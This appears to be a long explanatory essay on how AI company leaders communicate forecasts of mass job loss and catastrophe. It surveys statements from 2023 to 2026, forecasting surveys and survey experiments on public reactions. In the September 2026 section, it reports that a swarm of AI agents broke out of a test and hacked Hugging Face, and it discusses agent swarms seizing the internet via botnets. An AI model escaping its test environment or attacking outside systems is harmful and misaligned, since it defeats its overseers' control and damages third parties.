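# How AI leaders should communicate forecasts of mass job loss and catastrophe

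## What have AI leaders forecast, and who objects to how they say it?

Since 2023 the heads of several AI companies have warned that their technology may put many people out of work and, at worst, cause a global catastrophe. The best known of them is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has given similar warnings but has also complained about such warnings. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI systems run on, thinks such talk does harm. So does Yann LeCun, a former head of AI research at Meta and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

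Some of this dispute is about whether the forecasts are right, and the rest is about how to communicate them. People who agree on the odds can still disagree about how bluntly to speak, whom to address, what numbers to use, and whether an executive is the right person to do it at all.

### The statements, 2023 to 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the first statement that most of the leading executives signed. It was one sentence long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. No leader from Meta did, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. On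 the page hosting the *Statement on AI Risk*, they explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared that concern. The sentence gives no date, no likelihood and no account of how extinction would happen, so someone who put the risk at one in a thousand and someone who put it at one in two could both have signed it honestly.

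Two years later, the focus moved to jobs. In a 28 May interview, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs in fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting within one to five years, and that unemployment could reach 10–20%. The bottom of that range equals the US peak after the 2008 financial crisis. Amodei wanted governments and other AI companies to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming.

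He repeated the number in January 2026 with different verbs. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) reported on his essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In the extracts that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) printed on 26 January, he wrote that AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs" within one to five years. "Will" is firmer than "could", but "disrupt" is much vaguer than "wipe out", since it would presumably include jobs that change completely but that people still hold. He kept the window at one to five years although eight months had passed, which moved its far end from mid-2030 to early 2031.

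In the essay, Amodei also feared that AI would let disturbed individuals without scientific training carry out biological attacks, with "casualties potentially in the millions or more". He thought such an attack was unlikely to happen as soon as it became possible, but he worried about the cumulative risk across millions of people and several years. He described the essay as an attempt to "jolt people awake".

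Other executives made similar statements that season. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, said on television that AI would weaken the economic and political power of highly educated voters. OpenAI published a policy paper in April that proposed a 32-hour working week and a public wealth fund, and Altman compared the package to the New Deal, according to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* in the newsletter freesystems. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already complained that the executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public," a remark quoted in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*. In April there was also a dispute over whether such talk encourages violence.

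In May 2026 the tone changed, at least about jobs. Huang told Channel News Asia that executives who blamed AI for their layoffs were being "too lazy", and added, "I think we're scaring people and that's irresponsible." Altman told a conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to remove more entry-level office jobs by then than it had, and that "my intuitions were just off". CTV News, which reported both remarks, counted Amodei among those who had softened their tone. He had recently predicted that even if AI automated 90% of jobs, people would do the remaining 10% and be vastly more productive. A few weeks later, Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* quoted Altman as saying that he and his team had been right about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its effect on white-collar work.

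It is hard to tell how far Amodei retreated. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes a "decent possibility" that AI would cause significant and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts. The passage gives no percentage or year, but omitting a number doesn't retract it. The press went on attributing the number to him, often in a stronger form than the original. In early May, Angelo (2026) wrote in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* that Amodei "still says AI will wipe out half" of entry-level white-collar work, though in the 2025 interview he said "could".

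In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in an essay on X that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. He was describing the current labour market, while his chief executive, Amodei, had warned about one that might exist by 2030, so their views conflict less than Fortune (2026) suggested when it presented them as sharply at odds. The same month Huang told Mike Allen, a co-founder of Axios, that the warnings had served their purpose and the industry should now talk about something else. In August Altman said on David Senra's podcast that AI builders had spent years talking about extinction and job loss and had "not as a field done a very good job" of explaining the benefits or how to limit the harms.

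Less than three weeks after that podcast made the news, Altman was calling for AI development to slow down. The softer talk had been about jobs, while the September warnings were about catastrophe. On 8 September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Researchers had left with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, pointed out that it was new for senior people still at the company to endorse the view in public. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% over the next decade, according to The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026).

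On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it improves its models. One reason was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then try to bring in authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

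Elon Musk, who owns a rival company, answered "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Sam Altman posted, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). In a longer post two days later, Altman warned against two extremes and explained that pacing did not mean stopping, according to a Chinese report (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI CEO详谈放慢AI发展脚步原因*). The same report carried President Trump's reply that the people who say AI will destroy the world are the ones who, not long before, said climate change would.

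### Telling the claims apart

These statements are different kinds of claim, and evidence bears on each differently, though reporters tend to call them all "warnings" or "predictions".

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, with a date and a probability, stated or implied. Amodei's 2025 statement about jobs is a forecast with an explicit date, but its only indication of probability is the word "could", which is a weakness. If unemployment is 6% in 2030, nobody will be able to show that the statement was wrong, because saying that something could happen allows for it not happening.

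A conditional forecast is a claim about what will happen if certain conditions hold. In his September essay, for example, Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was assuming that AI keeps improving at its present rate, and that the swarm is as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face but more capable. A reader can agree that these conditions could lead to that outcome and still doubt that they will hold. If companies slow down and no botnet appears, that doesn't show he was wrong.

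News coverage can easily drop the conditions attached to a forecast. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026) reported that Hubinger thought current risks were low and that his figure applied to a future "without proper safeguards". Its headline included no such condition, and neither did the headline or summary of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

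A scenario describes one possible future and gives no probability. In the 2025 interview, Amodei imagined a world in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year, the budget balances, and "20% of people don't have jobs". This scenario is useful because it shows that mass unemployment could arrive together with a boom. But the Axios reporters called it "one very possible scenario", which brought it closer to a forecast.

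Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of institutions, such as the biological attack with millions of casualties in Amodei's January essay. Existential risk, which Hubinger's figure refers to, is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. An attack that killed ten million people would be among the worst events in history, but more than 99% of humanity would survive it.

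A frame is the aspect of a subject that a message puts first, so two messages can frame the same technology differently. In August, Altman objected to presenting AI as a bargain in which people give up some autonomy for cures and cheaper goods. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026) reported that he preferred to present it as "more power and personal freedom".

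Ordinary polls can't settle whether a warning, or the way it is framed, changes what people think. NBC News found in early 2026 that only 26% of US voters viewed AI positively, but those voters had also been reading about data centres, layoffs and deepfakes, so the result can't be put down to what executives said. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning what people read. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that researchers recruit 2,000 people, give a random half of them Amodei's forecast about jobs and the other half a text on gardening, and then ask everyone how strongly they support a tax on AI companies, from 0 to 100. Because the groups were chosen at random, the researchers can attribute a difference between them to the text.

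The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average answers. If the first group averages 54 and the second 50, the effect is 4 points. Researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary around the average, to compare studies that used different scales. With a standard deviation of 25, the effect would be 4/25, or 0.16 standard deviations. Most people would call that small, because the two groups' answers would overlap almost entirely. Researchers could still detect it with high confidence in a large enough sample, so readers learn little from "the message had an effect" without the effect size.

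### Four views on how to speak

People in this debate don't fall into camps. LeCun wants executives both to stop alarming students and to leave labour forecasts to economists. Altman has taken several sides within a single year.

Amodei argues for plain warnings mainly because preparation takes time. Laws take years and AI models change in months, so he thinks nobody will have prepared if nobody speaks until the damage shows up in the statistics. In 2025 he said that the makers of the technology have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He thought workers would be "a little bit better off if we just managed to successfully warn people", even if nothing else changed. In June 2026 he denied wanting to be a "prophet of doom" and wrote that he had spoken up to give policymakers and companies "the best chance to adapt and respond". He knew it sounds odd for a manufacturer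 to tell people to worry about its own product, and he asks those who don't believe him to consider what happens if he is right.

The same June essay also contains the best reason to doubt that an early warning is enough. Amodei conceded that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form AI's effects would take, so even people who wanted to design good policies found it difficult. People can use a warning only if they have some idea what to do about it. He seems to recognize this, since his warnings have come with increasingly specific proposals. In 2025 he mainly proposed a "token tax", which would give the government perhaps 3% of the revenue from AI models to redistribute. By 2026 his proposals included insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and mandatory testing of the most powerful models.

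People who want the frightening talk to stop object for different reasons. Huang disputes the facts. He asked how companies could have laid people off two years ago because of a technology that became useful six months ago. That is a good question for executives who blame AI for past layoffs, but it doesn't bear on a forecast about the years to 2030. By July he was also objecting to predictions of mass unemployment because the feared cuts had not happened, according to The News International's *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* (2026). The period covered by Amodei's 2025 forecast had begun about two months earlier. Huang thinks the industry should discuss safety with regulators and advertise the benefits of AI to everybody else.

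LeCun worries about how these forecasts affect the people who hear them. He told Axios in spring 2026 that some high school students were "actually kind of depressed" after reading that AI would take their jobs and then end the human race. He fears that they will make large decisions because of it, such as not going to college. This objection would hold even if the forecasts had some truth in them, because it concerns what a seventeen-year-old can do in response. LeCun gave no data on how common the problem is, and Angelo, who reported the remarks, knew of no research on it.

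In August, Altman complained that AI leaders' warnings left out the benefits of AI and the ways to limit the harm. He also disliked their lordly tone, which he parodied with the line "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts". He did not say that the warnings were false, and he had signed the extinction statement himself. An executive could therefore satisfy him without dropping any warnings. Amodei arguably does so already, since his September essay opens with the hope that AI will cure most major diseases within 5–10 years.

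LeCun also advised, "Don't listen to CEOs". He makes the familiar charge that their warnings double as a sales pitch, but he also thinks economists are better placed to judge the effects of AI. He sees "nothing qualitatively different between the previous technological revolutions and this one", and economists have studied the previous ones. Altman's admission that he got the technology right and the jobs wrong is, if anything, a stronger argument for this view than any LeCun gave, because it suggests that someone can predict how good a model will be without knowing what employers will do with it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, found a similar gap when it surveyed economists. According to freesystems, they disagreed more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about whether AI would advance.

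The economists' unemployment forecasts are much lower than Amodei's. They expected a rate of around 5%, and only 6% in 2030 even if AI progress turned out to be rapid. Their forecasts for 2050 are less reassuring, with the share of adults working or looking for work under rapid progress ranging from roughly 45% to 65%. The 6% figure also assumes rapid progress, and the people who build the models have a claim to be heard on how likely that is. The newsletter's author wants AI companies to concentrate on measurement, publishing data on how people use AI and where it displaces workers, and to leave the bargaining over who gets what to those affected. Anthropic already publishes an index of how people use Claude, and Amodei has asked governments to collect more data, so he and the critics hold similar views on measurement.

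The last objection is to the focus on existential risk. Sauvik Das, who works on AI and security at Carnegie Mellon University, said in September 2026 that the media hype about it was "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening". He had not yet seen a convincing account of how it could come about, and he pointed to shortages of chips and data that hold the models back. ABC30's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) also includes remarks by Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, who takes the danger seriously but describes it much more concretely. Her example was a vague instruction that sends a swarm of agents to attack hospitals instead of Hugging Face. A hospital administrator could act on that warning, but it's much harder to say what anyone outside the AI companies should do about a 10% chance of extinction.

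Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered a version of this objection in 2023. He listed misuse and misinformation as immediate risks and argued that governments should address them and "also seriously confront" the threat to human existence. He compared that threat to pandemics, which got little public attention before COVID-19. His reply holds only if people can worry about both kinds of risk at once, without headlines about extinction taking attention away from present harms.

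## How firm are the forecasts themselves?

An executive who wants to stay within the evidence can say that AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, and that companies seem to be hiring fewer young people for the kinds of work AI does well. The statistics don't support the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment. Amodei's figure of 10–20% unemployment within five years is far above what the typical economist expects. Executives, like everyone else, can offer only their own judgement about catastrophe.

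### What forecasters expect for jobs

The most detailed study of expectations is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the US public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

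Respondents first forecast outcomes for 2030 and 2050 without assuming a particular pace of AI progress. They then repeated the forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and said how likely each pace was. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. The design separates two questions that people often confuse, whether AI will become that capable and whether employers would then need fewer workers.

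The main measure was labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It catches something that unemployment misses, because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. AI could therefore push millions of people out of work without the unemployment rate coming near 10%. The US participation rate was 62.6% in January 2025, and these are the median forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected:

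| Group | 2030 | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050 | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Some of the fall is due to an ageing population rather than AI. To estimate AI's share, the researchers compared the economists' rapid and slow scenarios. Starting from 62% in early 2026, participation falls 7 points by 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 2.8 points if it is slow. The 4.2-point difference, applied to roughly 270 million adults, is about 11 million people, which the researchers rounded to 10 million. They warn that this is only a rough measure of AI's effect, because a world with rapid AI progress would differ from a slow one in other ways too.

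Ten million lost jobs would be a very large change, but the losses are spread over more than 20 years and depend on a scenario that economists think unlikely. The economists expect unemployment to hardly change, the newsletter freesystems reported. Even the AI experts expected unemployment of only 8% in 2050 after rapid progress, below the bottom of Amodei's range for 2030. Respondents were much less sure than these medians suggest, and the economists thought that labor force participation after rapid progress could fall to about 45% by 2050.

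Karger and colleagues also broke down the spread in the forecasts by source. For labor force participation in 2050, about 60% came from each economist's own uncertainty and another 40% from disagreement about what would happen to the economy at a given level of AI progress. Disagreement about how fast AI would progress accounted for only 0.2%. The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite in 2025, that people disagree about the AI and not about the economics.

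If Karger and colleagues are right, an AI executive who convinces a sceptical economist that the next models will be astonishing still has to explain why employers would respond by cutting staff, and why new jobs wouldn't replace the old ones. But the 0.2% is probably too low, because two economists who both chose "rapid" may have pictured quite different machines, and the method would count that difference as a disagreement about economics.

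The study has other limitations. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and the final sample was 121 economists and AI experts. Only two of the 69 economists came from a group of prominent invitees, such as Nobel laureates. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards past trends. People who expect AI to go well beyond the rapid scenario by 2030, as some in the industry do, could accept every number in the table and still expect worse outcomes.

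### What has happened to jobs so far

Workers' own forecasts are gloomy. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,000 US workers between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Among those who used AI at work, the average was 25%, and it rose with hours of use.

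The researchers then looked for signs that this was happening. They scored occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up, and compared how job postings and layoffs changed in more and less exposed occupations after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. An occupation with ten percentage points more predicted AI use had 2.7% fewer postings, relative to the others. The standard error was also 2.7 points, so the true effect could easily be zero, or a fall of up to about 8%. Workers in such an occupation were also 0.14 percentage points more likely to become unemployed in a given month, which again was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

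Hartley and colleagues conclude that the fears are "not borne out". That fairly describes their data, which end in February 2025 for postings and late 2025 for layoffs. But the upper limit of their estimate for layoffs is 0.37 percentage points a month, and the normal rate is around 1.1%, so they can't rule out a rise of a third. When they used another measure of exposure, which Anthropic built largely from how people use AI, they found a statistically significant 11% fall in postings. They distrust this result because companies that already need to cut costs may be the quickest to adopt AI, which would make AI look responsible for cuts that were coming anyway. They leave open whether the job losses workers fear could still come later.

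The strongest evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no economy-wide displacement in payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Companies were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than firing more, and the declines were concentrated in work where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

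The gap is growing. Measured the same way, it was about 15% in July 2025, according to 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作*, a Chinese commentary on the update. A speaker who quotes the 19% should not say that 19% of young people have lost their jobs to AI, because the figure is a comparison between two groups of young workers, not a count of layoffs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call their findings descriptive. The gap persists when they leave out technology companies, but it shrinks when they account for education. Part of it also began before generative AI was widespread, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

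Other researchers have looked for the same effect elsewhere, with mixed results. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined US unemployment from June to August 2026, when they thought an effect on new graduates should finally show. They found no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree, even after counting those who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. But fewer people were also leaving their jobs, and total employment at companies that used AI intensively was not clearly different from that at other companies.

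These results can all be true together. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop instead widens the gap that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen measured, but isn't unemployed. That would still be a loss to the graduate, but it is far less severe than half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappearing.

### How earlier forecasts about AI have scored

AI executives accused of exaggerating can point to a good record of forecasting the technology itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months took six to eighteen.

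His own forecasts show how large the errors were. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He expected faster progress than most, but the score reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

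Todd chose which forecasts to score, and benchmarks dominate his list. Forecasters did better in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, where the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. They were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and about 13 too low on a test of using a computer, so they missed in the same direction as Todd found. Older forecasts were not always too cautious. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared six-year-old predictions by 352 AI researchers with events and judged the overall pace "just right".

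None of this shows that the forecasts of mass job loss are right. Todd and most other forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, found a similar split on the prediction site Metaculus, where forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and somewhat overestimated economic indicators. Altman has likewise admitted that he was right about the technology and wrong about jobs.

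### How likely people think a catastrophe is

Estimates of catastrophic risk vary far more than forecasts about jobs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spend four months forecasting and debating such risks (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2% and 12%. Debate barely narrowed the gap. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is over 25 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction, even though theirs covers almost 80 years.

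It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. The superforecasters had the better record on ordinary questions, but Todd found that they underestimated AI more than anyone, and their 2022 estimates came before most of the progress he describes. The experts know the technology better, but some of them went into the field because they were already worried about AI, so their average partly reflects who chooses to become an expert.

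The wording of the question matters too. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others about the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The narrower risk can't be the larger one, since losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome. The mean for the broader question was about 16%, three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. A speaker could honestly say that researchers put the risk at 5%, 10% or 16%, and each figure would leave a different impression.

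Both questions also included disempowerment, so some respondents may have had in mind a future in which people survive but are no longer in control. An executive who reports the result as "a 5% chance that AI kills everyone" changes its meaning.

Questions about jobs have the same problem. In the same survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. They gave a 50% chance that all human occupations would be fully automatable by 2116, although the two outcomes sound nearly the same.

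### Which forecasts anyone can check

Amodei's unemployment forecast can be checked soon. The US government publishes the unemployment rate every month, so by 2030 we will know whether it has reached 10%. If unemployment does jump, though, people will argue over how much of the rise is due to AI and how much to a recession, as they already argue over the figures for young workers.

Conditional forecasts are harder to check. At most one of the three scenarios in the Institute's study will come close to what happens by 2030, so the forecasts that assumed the other two can never be tested. AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among those where their ability is still unknown. Executives therefore can't yet quote an AI system's conditional forecasts with confidence.

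A probability of extinction is even harder to check. Nobody would be left to do so after an extinction, and survival is only weak evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose a worried forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, a calm one gives 0.1%, and a listener trusts them equally. If ten years pass without extinction, the listener should favour the calm forecaster by 99.9 to 90, the ratio of the chances they gave to survival. That moves the listener's trust only from 50% each to about 53% for the calm forecaster and 47% for the worried one.

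Forecasters can usually test their probabilities against many events. If someone gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, about ten should happen, and a scoring rule can measure how far off the forecasts were. Human extinction from AI has no such set of events and no past cases from which to estimate a base rate. Its probability has to come from an argument about how AI might escape control and how well people would respond, so a listener can judge the number only by judging the argument.

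Some intermediate steps can be tested, however. If AI keeps improving at its present rate and nothing like the swarm attack Amodei warned of has happened by September 2027, that will count against his judgement far more than a decade without a catastrophe would count against Hubinger's.

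## Do forecasts of AI job loss change what people believe or want from government?

Amodei hopes that a successful warning will help workers and lawmakers prepare. Since 2019, researchers have tested part of that hope in survey experiments about automation with more than 25,000 people, mostly in the US and Europe. Reading a single text often makes people a little more worried about jobs in general. It changes their views on policy less often, and usually only slightly.

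### Warnings about jobs in general

The experiment closest to Amodei's forecast tested whether the predicted date matters. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI and robotics to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group received no timeline. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, said how worried they were, and rated policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and funding for retraining.

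UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) reports in its abstract that the three forecasts together raised concern about technological unemployment but didn't change policy preferences. Earlier dates generally raised neither concern nor support for the policies. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, and Menon and Zhang suggested that people may have found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption.

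They did not test credibility, though, and the special effect of 2060 may not be real. One estimate can be statistically significant while two nearly identical ones fall just short. The sample was also too small to detect subtle differences. By a standard rule, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations, where n is the number of people in each of the two groups compared. If the four groups were equal, each had 610 people, so the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two dates only if it was at least about 0.16 standard deviations. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large effect of near dates, but it could easily have missed a small one.

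Zhang found much the same before ChatGPT existed. In three studies, later published as *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), Zhang gave people evidence that automation threatened American jobs more than immigration or trade did. The evidence corrected their views about the threat to jobs. But it didn't change their views on immigration and trade, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). Zhang told Harvard's Berkman Klein Center that raising awareness also didn't increase support for policies to prepare workers for future disruption.

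*Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) tested the effect of a news story instead of a statistic. In August and September 2022, 2,977 Americans read a short article about a food manufacturer that was laying off 20% of its workforce. Some read that machines would take over part of the production. The control group read about the same layoffs with no cause given.

Knowing that machines were responsible made almost no difference. Support for retraining and financial help differed by 0.002 standard deviations between the two groups, and support for taxing and regulating firms by 0.03. The experiment could reliably detect effects of about 0.13. But both groups had read about people losing their jobs, and about three quarters of the control group already supported retraining and financial help. Ladreit's result shows that Americans want about as much help for workers replaced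 by machines as for workers laid off for an unstated reason. It doesn't show whether news of mass layoffs changes people's views.

### Telling workers about their own jobs

Effects were larger when workers saw a job-loss probability for their own occupation. Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed 4,284 US workers and jobseekers aged 24 to 54 in March and April 2022. Respondents first estimated their chance of losing their job, or failing to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average estimate was 35%. Half then saw an average job-loss probability for people in their occupation and how it compared with their own estimate. The other half saw neither.

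The number was the average guess that workers in the same occupation had given in a May 2020 survey, not a scientific forecast. Golin and Rauh told some respondents that it came from expert economists at Oxford, who had in fact analysed the survey, and told others that it came from people like them. The stated source made no statistically significant difference.

Golin and Rauh measured the effect of surprise, the gap between the number a worker saw and the worker's own guess. They combined answers about taxes, unemployment benefits and a basic income into an index of support for redistribution. A gap of 100 percentage points raised this index by 0.22 standard deviations in their regression table, although they report 0.34 in the text. Seeing a number, whatever it was, added about 0.06 standard deviations.

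Few people will hear a forecast that differs from their own estimate by 100 percentage points. If a junior analyst thinks her risk is 35% and then hears that it is 50%, the figures in the table imply that her support for redistribution would rise by 0.06 + 0.15 × 0.22, or roughly 0.09 standard deviations. That is about two points on a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25.

People who received very bad news, a number at least 50 points above their own guess, reacted more strongly. They wanted the average income tax rate to be 4 percentage points higher and were 9 points more likely to say they would join a union. Their preferred basic income roughly doubled (a rise of 77 log points). Good news had no systematic effect on support for redistribution, so it didn't offset the effect of bad news.

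The most alarming averages people were told deserve some suspicion, because they probably came from tiny samples. The largest surprise in the data was 100 points, meaning that someone who saw no risk was told that the average in their occupation was 100%. An average can only be that high if every worker surveyed in the occupation was certain of losing their job, so presumably very few were surveyed. The results still show how people react to an alarming number.

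The most important result for Amodei's case is that giving people a higher forecast did not increase their intentions to retrain or switch occupation. It did increase their intentions to join a union, but Golin and Rauh combined all three intentions into another index, and that barely changed. In the control group, people who feared automation more were much more likely to say they would do these things. Workers who were certain they would lose their job scored almost a full standard deviation higher on the index than those who saw no risk.

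A poll that finds frightened workers planning to retrain therefore can't show that frightening more workers would make them retrain. In this experiment, the warning led workers to want more protection from the government and unions, which may be sensible but is a different kind of preparation from learning a new trade.

Bad news may also have put some people off politics. A 100-point surprise raised the share who did not intend to vote by about 5 percentage points, although the estimates for smaller ranges of surprise were not individually statistically significant. Other experiments have found that framing AI as a cause of job loss lowers trust in democracy.

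### What happens when people hear good news

*The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) tested whether the facts would calm people down about job loss, as critics of the warnings could hope. Its participants were 5,147 workers and jobseekers in the US and Germany in early 2019. More than half expected digital technology to increase unemployment, and about a quarter were concerned about losing their own job to it within five years.

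One group read that digital technology does "not necessarily" reduce employment, because it can make firms more competitive and lead them to hire. The text cited a study of robots in 17 advanced economies, where total hours worked had stayed the same. Readers became less concerned about rising unemployment, by about 0.15 standard deviations compared with a control group. Their worries about their own jobs fell only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant.

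Another group read that more qualified workers had displaced less qualified ones. This had little effect, probably because almost 90% of respondents already expected automation to affect social groups unequally.

The reassuring text did not change average demand for government policies, but two groups reacted in opposite ways. People who had expected technology to raise the value of human work wanted less intervention after reading it, while those who had expected little change wanted somewhat more. Pessimists became less worried about unemployment but didn't change their views on policy. Arntz and colleagues speculate that reassurance makes government help seem less necessary to some people while convincing others that the problem is small enough for governments to solve.

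They also entered respondents in a lottery for $1,000 and let them pledge some or all of the prize to charities, such as food banks and groups that teach digital skills. The reassuring text had no clear effect on these donations. An executive could not honestly reuse the text today, since its evidence was about industrial robots and has little bearing on language models.

### Political statements and real petitions

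*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy. In October and early November 2024, respondents read either a statement by a fictitious politician or no statement. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both to protect workers and to promote AI.

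People were worried and wanted action even without a statement. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% thought that politicians should intervene. This is how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gives job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
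| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (not significant) |

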